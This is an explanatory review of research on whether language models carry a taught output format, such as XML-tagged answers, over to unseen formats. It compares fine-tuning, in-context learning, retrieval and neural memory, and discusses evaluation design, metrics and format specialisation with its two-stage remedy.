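# Transfer to unseen output formats in language models: fine-tuning, in-context learning and retrieval compared

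## What is an output format, and how can a model be taught a new one?

An output format is the form a language model's answer must take, as distinct from its content. Software that reads a model's output usually depends on the format. For example, a program written to read "Paris" from inside a pair of tags will fail on the bare word, even though the word is right. Developers often need a model to use a format it does not use by default, and they would like what it learns to carry over to formats they did not teach. Whether this happens depends a good deal on how they teach the model.

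In *Tell Me What To Learn*, Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026) trained models on short documents of facts, each written in JSON, YAML, CSV or TOML. Some documents came with an instruction to ignore the facts and use the document's formatting in every later answer. The researchers then gave the trained models documents in XML, which they had kept out of the training data, with the same kind of instruction.

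Many of the facts in these documents are deliberately false. For example, if an XML document contains the line "Angola is located in Antarctica" and a user later asks where Angola is, the right answer is `<reply>Africa</reply>`, which uses the document's format but the location the model already knew. Here is that answer in all five notations.

| Format type | Template with the key "reply" | In the training data? |
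|---|---|---|
| JSON | `{'reply':'Africa'}` | yes |
| YAML | `reply: 'Africa'` | yes |
| CSV | `reply,'Africa'` | yes |
| TOML | `[reply] value = 'Africa'` | yes |
| XML | `<reply>Africa</reply>` | no |

A format type is a family of formats with one syntax, such as JSON. A template is one format within that family, such as JSON with the key "reply". Every question in the set-up includes the words "Answer in only one word". Nothing in the question suggests XML, and if anything this instruction encourages the model to give just the bare word.

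### Format, request form and answer type

Researchers use the word "format" for at least three things, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others. In the XML case, the wording of the question stays fixed and the shape of the answer changes. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) study the reverse in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. Their models must give the same bare name after "The capital of X is" and after "- Capital of X:", and a model can complete the plain statement correctly yet fail on the list entry. They call these different ways of eliciting one fact "request forms". Since the required output is the same in both cases, the model's difficulty is in retrieving the fact, rather than in producing a new kind of output.

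Answer type is the kind of response a question allows, such as a letter from a list of options, true or false, a filled-in blank, or free text. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote each multiple-choice question as a true/false claim, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open-ended question, keeping the underlying fact the same. Answer type is technically part of the output format, since it limits what an answer may look like, but changing it also changes the task. Picking Africa out of four options is a different task from naming it unaided, whereas writing `<reply>Africa</reply>` instead of "Africa" requires no extra knowledge of geography.

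Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, count both wrappers and answer types as formats. Their fifteen formats include bold type, bullet lists, JSON and YAML, but also answering a multiple-choice question with an option's letter or with its text. Mistral-7B averaged 58.69% accuracy when answering with letters and 4.22% when answering with text. That gap is no evidence of how well Mistral would handle an unfamiliar tag.

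### Putting the format into the weights

The most familiar way to teach a model a format is supervised fine-tuning: further training on a chosen set of examples, each of which pairs an input *x* with a wanted output *y*. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss,

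loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which adds up, over the tokens of the wanted output, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to bring the loss down. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the outcome as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, the old weights plus a change with just as many numbers in it. After that the developer can throw the examples away. The change stays in the model and bears on every later answer, whatever the prompt.

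The obvious way to teach a model XML is to train it on questions with answers in `<reply>` tags. The tag tokens count toward the loss just as "Africa" does, so the model should learn the tags quickly. But the developer would have to train the model again for each new format. Bennett and colleagues set a harder test by training on the other four notations and checking whether the model learns a general rule, something like "copy the template of the document". Minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee that it will, because their training data contain only forty templates, and a model that learned them one by one could reach the same low loss as a model that learned the rule.

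Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a more efficient way to fine-tune. Hu and colleagues freeze each original weight matrix W₀, of size *d* × *k*, and train only a correction BA, where B is *d* × *r*, A is *r* × *k*, and the rank *r* is very small. An input *x* gives W₀x + BAx. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with *r* = 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. Only the small matrices need to be stored for each task, which in one configuration cut the file for GPT-3 (175 billion weights) from 350 GB to 35 MB. A developer could keep separate adapters for XML and JSON and swap them as needed, or permanently add one to the weights. LoRA minimizes the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning, so its efficiency is no reason by itself to expect better transfer.

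### Putting the format into the prompt

In-context learning does not change the model's weights. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version, in which the user puts worked examples, each with its right answer, before the new input, and the model continues the pattern. The prompt can also include instructions and whole documents. The in-context system that Bennett and colleagues tested puts all the documents and instructions so far before each question, so the full XML document, including its tags, is in the prompt when the model answers. The model still has to connect a question that asks for one word with an instruction that may be several documents earlier.

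Putting a document in the prompt does not change the model itself, so the document has to stay there for every question about it. This can take a lot of memory. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) found that a small model needed more than 12 GB of extra memory to answer a question about a text of 128,000 tokens.

Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), limits the prompt to texts that seem relevant. The system stores each text outside the model with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and fetches the texts whose vectors are closest. Bennett and colleagues store every document together with its instruction and fetch up to four such pairs per question. The rest is in-context learning with a shorter prompt. The store persists and keeps each text's exact wording.

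This kind of search looks like a poor fit for the XML case. The phrase "Angola is located in" resembles other text about Angola or continents more than it resembles an instruction about tags, so the search may well miss the one item that specifies the answer's format.

### Putting the format into a neural memory

A neural memory also stores new material separately from the ordinary weights, but as vectors that the model reads directly rather than as text. Bennett and colleagues took their design from *MEMORYLLM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which gave each layer of a language model its own pool of memory tokens. A layer is one of the model's successive processing steps, and a memory token is a vector of the kind that the layer already works with. Wang, Gao and colleagues' version of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, has 7,680 memory tokens in each of its 32 layers, or about a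 billion numbers in all.

To write a document into memory, the model processes it together with the last *K* memory tokens of each layer. The final *K* output vectors become new memory tokens, and the system drops *K* old ones at random. To read, the model attends to the whole pool while it answers, much as it attends to the words of a prompt. The ordinary weights stay fixed. Each write removes a share *K*/*N* of the existing memory tokens, so after *N*/*K* writes about 1/e (37%) of a document's tokens survive. For long runs of documents, Bennett and colleagues use an extension, *M+* (2025), which moves the displaced tokens into a long-term store and retrieves the most relevant ones to answer a question.

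Wang and colleagues proposed their memory partly as an alternative to weight editing, which makes targeted changes to a model to replace a particular fact. Editing typically handles one sentence at a time, and an instruction like "answer in XML from now on" seems hard to express as that kind of edit.

The original MemoryLLM takes in only a document. Bennett and colleagues changed the writing step so that the model processes the learning instruction along with the document, and trained it so that the instruction affects what goes into memory. In the XML case, the model passes once over the document and the instruction, which leaves 256 vectors in each layer. The text is then discarded, so if later answers come out in XML, the format must have reached them through those vectors.

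### Why the methods are not clean alternatives

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and a prompt supplies information, so a developer can use both, though much of the literature treats fine-tuning and in-context learning as alternatives. Bennett and colleagues built plain in-context and retrieval systems, as well as versions of each fine-tuned on the same data as the neural memory, so that the weights could adapt to using documents and instructions in the prompt. The neural memory is also fine-tuned, with a cross-entropy loss on its answers, and its weights stay fixed only after that training. The neural memory then adopted XML in 67.4% of cases, while the fine-tuned in-context and retrieval systems almost never did, so whether a system was fine-tuned cannot explain the difference.

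*Doc-to-LoRA* turns a prompt into weights. Charakorn and colleagues train a second network that reads a document once and produces a LoRA adapter for the main model, which can then answer questions without the document in its prompt. The training builds on context distillation, in which a model learns to give the same answers without the document as it gives with it. The main tests concerned the content of documents rather than output formats. In the XML case, if the model still answers in bare words with the XML document in its prompt, an adapter that imitates it perfectly will do the same.

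A label such as "in-context" or "fine-tuned" is therefore not enough to interpret any of these results. The reader needs to know what training the model had before the new format was introduced, and where the format is held when the model is given a question.

### What "unseen" means

Researchers test transfer by holding some formats out of the adaptation data, the examples they use to fine-tune or otherwise adapt the model. An "unseen" format is one that is absent from those examples, though it may have appeared in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. XML very probably did, because pretraining data contains so much web markup and code.

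*Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (2026), a benchmark study of structured output, lists XML as a widely adopted format, along with JSON and YAML. An earlier benchmark, *StructEval* (2025), also covers XML, and its tested models include Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from the same family as the models that Bennett and colleagues adapted. More direct evidence comes from Do and colleagues, who compared seven ways to wrap an answer across four models. On average, the models followed the instruction most reliably when it asked for `<ANSWER>` tags, and less reliably when it asked for bold type, double brackets or quotation marks. The name of the notation is not new in the XML test either, because the instruction there lists XML among its examples of formatting styles.

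A notation that is new in the stronger sense would test something different. TOON, the notation named in the benchmark study's title, is recent enough that many models will have seen little of it in pretraining, so they could fail simply because they don't know the syntax. That explanation is weak for XML. A model that answers "Africa" instead of `<reply>Africa</reply>` can almost certainly write the tags, and would very likely do so if the question explicitly asked for them.

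## How do researchers test whether a format has transferred?

Researchers hold some formats out of the training data to help them tell transfer from memorisation. How well this works depends on which formats they hold out and what else changes with the format.

### Dividing the formats

Bennett and colleagues combined five format types with twelve keys (words such as "reply", "answer" and "payload") to make 60 templates, which they divided into three sets.

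| Set | Templates | What is new to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40: JSON, YAML, CSV and TOML, with ten keys each | nothing |
| Validation | 8: the same four types, with the keys "text" and "content" | the key |
| Out-of-distribution test | 12: XML, with all twelve keys | the syntax, and in two cases the key as well |

"Out-of-distribution" means that the test material differs in kind from the training data. Here the whole format type is missing from it.

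The two held-out sets test changes in wording and syntax. `{'text':'Africa'}` has a new word in a syntax the model was trained on, while `<reply>Africa</reply>` changes the syntax but keeps a word from training. Only the XML templates with "text" and "content" combine a new word with a new syntax. Failing on just those two would lower a model's average over the twelve by only 17 points, so the scores for individual templates are worth checking too.

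Researchers differ in what they hold out from training. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on making models less sensitive to prompt wording, uses a validation split that keeps the training templates and holds out only the examples. A good validation score therefore shows that the model can handle new examples, but not whether it can handle new templates. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, test models on 58 new kinds of output constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They call these constraints out-of-domain, but their training constraints also cover counting, copying and formatting, so much of the test is closer to a new key than to a new format type.

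### What the three scores could reveal

A model could draw several different lessons from the forty training templates, and each lesson predicts a different set of scores.

| What the model has learned | Training formats | Validation formats | XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty templates, one by one | pass | fail | fail |
| "Keep the syntax, copy the key", for the four known types | pass | pass | fail |
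| "Copy the document's wrapper", whatever it is | pass | pass | pass |

Real scores are rarely easy to interpret. If a model uses the right XML template 60% of the time, for example, it may have learned to copy wrappers but often miss the instruction to do so, or it may copy some tags reliably and others never.

Wrong answers can show whether part of a format has transferred, which the score alone doesn't reveal because it counts them all as failures. If the model writes `{'reply':'Africa'}` after an XML document, it has evidently picked up the key but reverted to a syntax from training. If it writes a bare "Africa", there is no sign that the instruction had any effect.

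Even passing all three sets would not prove that the model copies wrappers in general. The model probably knows XML from pretraining, so it might write a standard tag from memory and copy only the key. An invented notation, such as `~~reply~~ Africa`, would be a better test of copying.

The XML score also needs a baseline. If a model already adopted XML before the training, its success afterwards would be no evidence that the training transferred. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, build the baseline into their measure of transfer, which they call gain:

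gain = score after training − score before training.

Researchers also calculate a normalised gain, which is the gain divided by the room for improvement (100% minus the score before training). A model that goes from 20% to 60% gains 40 of a possible 80 points, so its normalised gain is 50%.

### Format accuracy and format selectivity

Bennett and colleagues measure format accuracy and format selectivity. Format accuracy is how often the model uses the required format when it is supposed to use one. Format selectivity is how often it ignores a document's formatting when instructed to. Both matter because most documents come with an instruction to learn something other than the format.

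A selectivity of 100% is informative only when the model's format accuracy is well above zero. If a test has 100 questions that call for a document's format and 100 that call for ignoring it, a model that answers all 200 with a bare word has a format accuracy of 0% and a selectivity of 100%. This does not show that it can tell the two situations apart, because it never adopts a format. Most of the systems that Bennett and colleagues compared have exactly these two scores.

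This model would have a respectable plain average of 50%, but so would a model that copies every wrapper it sees. The harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b) for two scores *a* and *b*, is zero for both models. Bennett and colleagues use a harmonic mean to combine their scores for learning facts, but they report the two format scores separately, which is even more informative.

Format accuracy also partly measures whether a model keeps using the format, because later answers about other documents must follow it too. Even a refusal should be written as `<reply>Sorry</reply>`.

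### Scoring the wrapper and the word inside it

Bennett and colleagues check the format with regular expressions, which are search patterns that a program compares with the model's text. A pattern for the example above might require an opening `<reply>` tag, some text and a closing `</reply>` tag. The text can be anything, so `<reply>Antarctica</reply>` passes the format check even when the right answer is Africa.

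To check the content, the scoring program skips the wrapper and uses the model's probabilities for the first token after `<reply>`. Without this step, a model that switched to XML would seem to get geography questions wrong, because its answer would begin with a piece of a tag instead of the name of a continent. The program also strips the wrapper before checking whether an answer is a refusal.

Checks that use simple patterns can reject an answer for trivial reasons, so Pyatkin and colleagues give both a strict and a loose score. For the loose score, they also check versions of the answer without some font markings and without the first or last line, which might say something like "Here is your answer". In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition in solving linguistics puzzles, the scoring program matches answers to the key by position, so one missing line can lose a model credit for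 a whole row of correct answers. Light clean-up of the outputs raised one Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

*The Format Tax* (2026) describes a similar problem in measuring how much a required format harms a model's reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, the rules for extracting answers kept missing correct ones in unexpected markup, which made the harm look greater than it was. The estimate fell when the researchers used a language model to judge the answers instead.

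This kind of leniency is appropriate when scoring content. A strict check is usually better for the format itself, because a program that expects `<reply>` tags will fail if one is missing.

Some benchmarks merge the two scores. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) defines "output accuracy" as task accuracy multiplied by JSON validity. The two scores have to be multiplied for each answer before averaging. If 80% of answers are correct and 80% are valid JSON, anywhere from 60% to 80% could be both. Multiplying the averages gives 64%, which is right only if the two kinds of error are unrelated.

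*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) sets an answer's content scores to zero if the answer doesn't parse or breaks the required schema, the list of fields and types that the JSON must have. This suits a developer who wants to know how many answers are usable, but not someone who wants to know why the others failed. The paper also reports validity. GPT-5.4 met the schema in 99.3% of cases and got 79.8% of the values exactly right, so nearly all its errors were in content.

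### Common faults in the design

When XML is the only unseen format type, a result may reflect something peculiar to XML. For instance, XML is the only one of the five notations that repeats the key after the answer.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, show that results from a single unfamiliar test set can be misleading. They fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. One model with 30 billion weights scored 86.0% on one of these and 49.7%, no better than chance, on another. After removing the part of each score explained by performance on the original task, the researchers found no consistent relationship between scores on different datasets. Scores on the same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another. The experiments covered only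 this task, so I would treat them as a warning about testing formats, not as a measurement of format transfer.

A remedy is to hold out each category in turn. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with four categories of constraint. Leaving out the constraints on length or keywords lowered the test score most, while leaving out those on letter case or detectable format barely changed it. Doing the same for the 60 templates would mean training each system five times, with a different format type left out each time.

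Another fault is to use the validation formats to decide when to stop training. Bennett and colleagues stopped when the loss on their validation set no longer fell. This is normal practice, but it means the validation templates helped select the final model, so a high score on them slightly overstates transfer. The XML templates played no part in that decision, so the XML score is better evidence of transfer.

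Versions of one question can also end up in both the training and test sets. If a model trains on a multiple-choice question about Angola and is tested on the same question with a blank to fill in, it may get it right because it memorised the answer, whatever it has learned about answer types. Liu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the source questions before rewriting them, so that all twelve versions of a question (four answer types with three paraphrases each) stay in the same set.

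Bennett and colleagues keep their training facts out of the test, but all 1,896 facts in the validation set reappear among the 4,325 test facts. This overlap probably has a negligible effect on format accuracy, because the validation facts only influenced when training stopped, and a format instruction tells the model to ignore the document's facts.

A more serious problem arises when the content changes along with the format. In Bennett and colleagues' main test, the documents are in XML, and the instructions about facts and refusals also target categories absent from the training instructions, such as continents and religions. Each test episode also has ten documents instead of four. If a system does worse there than in training, the new format is only one possible reason. The obvious control is to run the same documents and instructions in a trained format, so that only the template differs.

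### Testing format and content separately

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to separate changes in syntax from changes in tools and situations. They train models to call software tools, which requires text in an exact syntax. One of their tests uses unfamiliar tools and situations but keeps the syntax from training, while the other uses both unfamiliar tools and a different syntax.

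Comparing scores on the two tests gives an estimate of how much the new syntax lowers performance. Researchers also need the untrained model's scores, because the new syntax may just be harder. When the syntax changed, one fine-tuned model's score fell from 24.1 to 0, while the untrained model's fell from 31.6 to 26.0, so difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the fine-tuned model's drop.

A full design would have four tests, one for each combination of old or new content with old or new format. Hao and colleagues didn't test familiar tools in a new syntax, so their results can't show whether a new format would reduce performance as much when everything else is familiar.

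Zhang and colleagues replace the two-way split with five distances from a training example, using programming problems. The tests, from nearest to farthest, are the training problem itself with a solution in Python, the same problem in C++, the same problem told as a different story, a different problem that needs the same kind of algorithm, and an unrelated problem. A similar scale for output formats could run from a trained template to a new key, a new syntax, and an invented notation.

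Researchers also compare fine-tuning methods at points in training where the methods do equally well on the original problems. Longer or stronger training tends to improve both memorisation and transfer, so without this matching, a method could look better at transfer only because it had learned more of the training set.

### Consistency on the same question

Average accuracy can hide a different kind of failure, in which a model knows an answer but gives it in only some formats. Liu and colleagues measure this question by question, across their four answer types. They count a question as solved in one answer type if the model gets at least two of its three paraphrases right. Write s_f(q) = 1 if the model solves question *q* in answer type *f*, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

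- pass@4 = the share of questions with Σ_f s_f(q) ≥ 1, solved in at least one answer type
- pass^4 = the share of questions with Σ_f s_f(q) = 4, solved in all four
- cross-format robustness = pass^4 / pass@4

The ratio leaves out questions that the model can't answer in any form. Here is an invented example with two models and four questions.

| Question | Model A solves it in | Model B solves it in |
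|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | all four |
| 2 | all four | multiple choice, true/false |
| 3 | none | fill-in-the-blank, open-ended |
| 4 | none | none |

Each model solves two of the four questions in each answer type, so both have an accuracy of 50%. Model A solves the same two questions every time, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 50%, a ratio of 1. Model B has a pass@4 of 75% and a pass^4 of 25%, a ratio of one third, because its success on two of the questions depends on the answer type.

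The ratio can mislead on its own. If Model B lost the ability to answer questions 2 and 3 in any form, its ratio would rise to 1 even though the model had become strictly worse. Random guessing also lowers the ratio by raising pass@4, because a model that guesses will get at least two of three true/false paraphrases right half of the time. It is safer to read the ratio alongside pass^4 and the accuracy for each answer type.

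Scoring is harder here than with wrappers, because a correct open-ended answer can take many forms. Liu and colleagues use rules to extract option letters and true/false verdicts where they can, and judge the rest by a majority vote of three language models. In a sample of 200 responses, the automatic scores matched those of human markers 95.33% of the time.

These measures concern answer types, but researchers could calculate them for wrappers too. A researcher could count a question as solved only if the answer has both the right word and the right template, then count how many questions a model solves in all twelve XML templates.

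## Why does fine-tuning tie a model to the formats it was trained on?

Fine-tuning teaches a model to use the training format on the training inputs, but the data often does nothing to discourage it from using that format everywhere else. If every training answer is in JSON, a model that uses JSON only on request and a model that always uses JSON can have the same training loss. A developer could get either one, depending on how training changes the weights.

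### Splitting the loss into format and content

An answer *y* has a format *f* and some content *a*. Its probability is the probability that the model chooses the format, times the probability that it then fills in the right content:

P(y | x) = P(f | x) × P(a | f, x)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the cross-entropy loss also has two parts:

−log P(y | x) = −log P(f | x) − log P(a | f, x)

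Suppose a model, before training, would answer a question with `{'reply': …}` 5% of the time, and would put the right continent inside half of those answers. The format part of the loss is 3.0 and the content part is 0.7. Training can therefore remove about four fifths of the loss by teaching the model only the format.

If every training answer uses the same format f, such as JSON, the format part of the loss is lowest when P(f | x) = 1 for every training input x. The model could achieve this by recognising that each input calls for JSON or by using JSON regardless of the input. Both fit the training data equally well, because no training input calls for another format.

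The format is also easier to learn because it is the same in every example. The answers "Africa" and "Asia" change the weights in different directions, but every answer in the dataset trains the model to produce the same opening bracket.

### A model with two parameters

A toy model shows what gradient descent does in this situation. Let a single number *z*, the logit, determine the probability of using the trained format:

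P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + w·c

Here *c* is 1 if the input calls for the trained format and 0 if it calls for another. The parameter *w* is the model's sensitivity to the request, and *b* is its tendency to use the trained format regardless of the request.

The loss is −log P. Its gradient is −(1 − P) for *b* and −(1 − P)·c for *w*. Throughout training *c* = 1, so the two gradients are equal and both parameters increase by the same amount. If both start at 0, each is 2 when the logit reaches 4.

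| | b | w | Uses trained format when asked for it (c = 1) | Uses it when asked for another (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logit of 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Logit of 8, after longer training | 4 | 4 | over 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Another way to reach a logit of 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Training has raised the chance of using the wrong format from 50% to 88%, and further training raises it to 98%. The solution in the last row fits the training data as well as *b* = *w* = 2 without raising that chance. Gradient descent doesn't find it because changing *b* and changing *w* improve the fit equally, so it changes both by the same amount.

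Real models rarely start from zero. One that already follows format requests fairly well might start at *b* = −2 and *w* = 4, so it uses the format 88% of the time when it is wanted and 12% of the time when it isn't. Training it to a logit of 4 gives *b* = −1 and *w* = 5, which raises the unwanted use from 12% to 27%. This is a much smaller increase than for a model that starts from zero.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove a related result for a larger model, a linear classifier. Each prompt is a vector and has one of two right answers, and the model can express each answer in *M* styles, such as "4" and "four". They split the weights into a part for the answer and a part for the style. If the model starts with no preference among styles, an average step of fine-tuning changes the weights for style *a* by

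(η/2) × (ρ(a) − 1/M) × μ

in the directions that have no bearing on the right answer. Here η is the step size, ρ(a) is the share of training answers that use the style, and μ is the average training prompt. If there are two styles and the teacher writes "four" 90% of the time, the middle term is 0.4.

The style weights therefore drift towards whatever the training prompts have in common, much as *b* rises in the toy model. Liang and colleagues also show that this drift can cause wrong answers on an earlier task, even when every training answer was correct, if the teacher's style preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. In their model, reinforcement tuning that rewards any correct answer causes no drift. That result depends on the model starting without a style preference and on the reward ignoring style, so it wouldn't apply to a reward for producing valid JSON.

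### Adding examples that call for another format

Now suppose half of the training inputs call for a different format, so *c* = 0, and have answers in that format. These examples push *b* down and don't change *w*. At first, the two kinds of example push *b* equally hard in opposite directions, so only *w* rises. As *w* grows, the original examples need less correction and push *b* up less, so *b* falls. Training moves towards values such as *b* = −4 and *w* = 8, where the model uses the first format 98% of the time when the input calls for it and 2% of the time when it doesn't.

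The balance of examples matters too. If only one in ten calls for the other format, *b* rises at first, because the upward push is nine times as strong as the downward one. It starts to fall only once the model uses the main format over 90% of the time on examples that call for it. A short training run could therefore leave a bias that a longer run would have removed.

These contrasts only cover the formats in the data. Bennett and colleagues' training set, with its four notations and bare-word answers, has many such contrasts. A constant bias towards JSON would raise the loss on the YAML examples, but a bias against XML would not raise the loss at all, because no training answer uses XML. The same training could teach a model to match its answers to a document's format and to choose only among the formats it was trained to produce.

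### Format specialisation in mT5

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, demonstrated this fault and called it format specialisation. They fine-tuned mT5-XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, on a dataset called RTE. For each of the 2,490 training examples, the model had to answer "True" or "False" to whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they also tested it on other tasks, with one worked example in each prompt.

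After 300 steps of fine-tuning, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of those two answers in more than 99% of its attempts to translate English into German. The tuned model wrote "True" when asked to summarise an article about a Formula One race.

Scores fell to almost zero on six of the eight other tasks. The two exceptions, CB and WiC, take "True" or "False" as answers, like the training task. On CB, which resembles the training task, accuracy rose from 46.43% to 73.21%. But when the researchers instead trained the model on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D, its scores on CB and WiC also fell to zero. This is good evidence that the answer format caused the drops.

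Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model learns the format before the content. They shuffled the RTE labels, so that each answer was still "True" or "False" but had no connection to the sentences. A model trained on these labels can learn the format but not how to tell whether one sentence follows from another. They then compared the gradients from the real and shuffled labels on the same inputs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

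At the first step the similarity was close to 1, so training on the real labels changed the model almost exactly as training on meaningless labels would have. By step 400 the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, and the model answered nearly all trivia questions with "True" or "False". The measurements cover only a few weight matrices, but they are consistent with the loss calculation above, where the format accounts for most of the early loss and is the same in every example.

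Later models have the same problem, even after instruction tuning has taught them to follow varied requests. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes three such models fine-tuned on 9,600 question–answer pairs with short answers. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the median reply length fell from 190 words to 20. The pass rate fell by 11 points for constraints on length and by at least 55 points for constraints on structure or specific content, such as a required format or ending. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell far less. The researchers scored that test from the probabilities the models gave to the answer options, so the models did not have to write anything.

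*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the share of mathematics problems a model solved from 40.6% to 65.0%. Each problem also came with a format constraint, such as using only lowercase letters, and the model's score for following these constraints fell from 50.1% to 21.3%.

A model that stops producing a format may still be able to interpret it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of those expansions. The models soon almost stopped producing the missing expansions, but they could still interpret them in a prompt and continue the text correctly until orders of magnitude more training eroded this ability. A model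 trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap.

The time a model takes to stop writing a form is inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time it takes to lose its internal representation of the form is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. We would expect the second pattern from random noise building up in the weights. The training signal makes the model stop writing the form, and this slow drift eventually erases the representation.

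### A two-stage remedy

Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model learns the format first, they could store it somewhere removable. Their method, ProMoT, has two stages:

1. They freeze the model and train a soft prompt, a series of 100 vectors that go in front of the input. These work like words in a prompt, except that training sets their values directly.
2. They freeze the soft prompt, keep it in front of every input, and fine-tune the model's weights.

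For a task with a different format, the user removes the soft prompt and keeps the tuned weights.

The toy model helps explain why this could work. The push on *b* is proportional to 1 − P. If the soft prompt has raised P from 0.5 to 0.98, the push on the model's own weights is about 25 times weaker when the second stage begins, and most of the remaining loss comes from content.

These are the results after training on RTE. Rouge-2 and BLEU measure how much a text overlaps with a reference summary or translation. The prompt included one worked example for every task except RTE.

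| Task | Untuned | Standard fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, the training task (accuracy) | 47.65 | 92.06 | 92.78 |
| CB, true/false answers (accuracy) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |
| Trivia questions (exact matches, %) | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| Summaries (Rouge-2) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
| Average of all eight other tasks | 17.52 | 15.43 | 20.10 |

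The average greatly understates the harm from standard fine-tuning, because the gain on CB offsets most of the losses on six other tasks. ProMoT kept performance on trivia and summarization at about its original level and did slightly better than standard fine-tuning on RTE itself.

The researchers also trained the model to translate English into French. Standard fine-tuning cut its average on the eight other tasks from 17.52 to 9.15, and its outputs for those tasks were often in French. With ProMoT the average was 18.87, and the score for English to German rose from 3.97 to 15.52. Training on French translation had apparently taught the model something that also helped it translate into German, once its output was no longer tied to French.

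Training in two stages is essential. When the researchers trained the soft prompt and the weights together, the trivia score was 0.75. A fixed random prompt did no better. In the French training, using LoRA in the first stage gave trivia scores of about 5, compared with 13.63 for the soft prompt.

Even so, ProMoT did not prevent all the damage. After the French training, the summary score was 1.49, compared with 6.41 for the untuned model. On PaLM 8B, which has a different architecture, ProMoT lowered the average from 26.09 to 22.37, while standard fine-tuning lowered it to 17.80. Wang and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and they could not guarantee how much of the format the soft prompt would absorb.

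The remedy also only preserves the untuned model's ability to copy a format from a worked example. It doesn't teach the model to apply what it learned about JSON to XML, as the XML test requires, and the user has to know when to remove the soft prompt.

### Does classification training do more harm than generation training?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that how much fine-tuning harms performance on other tasks depends on the kind of task used for training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and on generation tasks, such as writing summaries. The models trained on classification scored almost zero on generation because they mostly wrote class labels. Training on generation tasks usually did little harm to classification.

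*Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) measured the same asymmetry at many points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B. After fine-tuning on classification, scores on generation tasks were on average 61.4% lower than the untuned model's. After fine-tuning on generation, classification scores changed by 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. Sun and Dredze suggest the reason is that classification is a special case of generation. A model that can write sentences can also write the label "positive", while training a model to write only two labels leaves it with a much smaller set of outputs.

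The scoring probably exaggerates the difference between classification and generation. Both teams scored classification by comparing the model's probabilities for the permitted labels, so a model that would have written a whole paragraph could still be scored as correct if it gave "positive" a higher probability than "negative". The generation tests did not hide format errors in this way. The untuned OLMo models also did no better than chance on the classification tasks, so fine-tuning could hardly lower their accuracy.

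In the mT5 experiments, the model had to write the label itself. After training on French translation, its accuracy on CB with four worked examples fell from 51.79% to 32.14%, while its accuracy on WiC barely changed. This is weak evidence that generation training can harm classification when the model has to produce the answer, because CB has only 56 test questions and WiC accuracy was at chance throughout.

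Yang and colleagues also found that prompt layout affects how far the damage spreads. Their prompts for all tasks began with "###". When they gave the tasks different openings, a model trained on reviews produced summaries again, though it still failed to write questions. In terms of the toy model, the shared opening may have made every input look as though *c* = 1.

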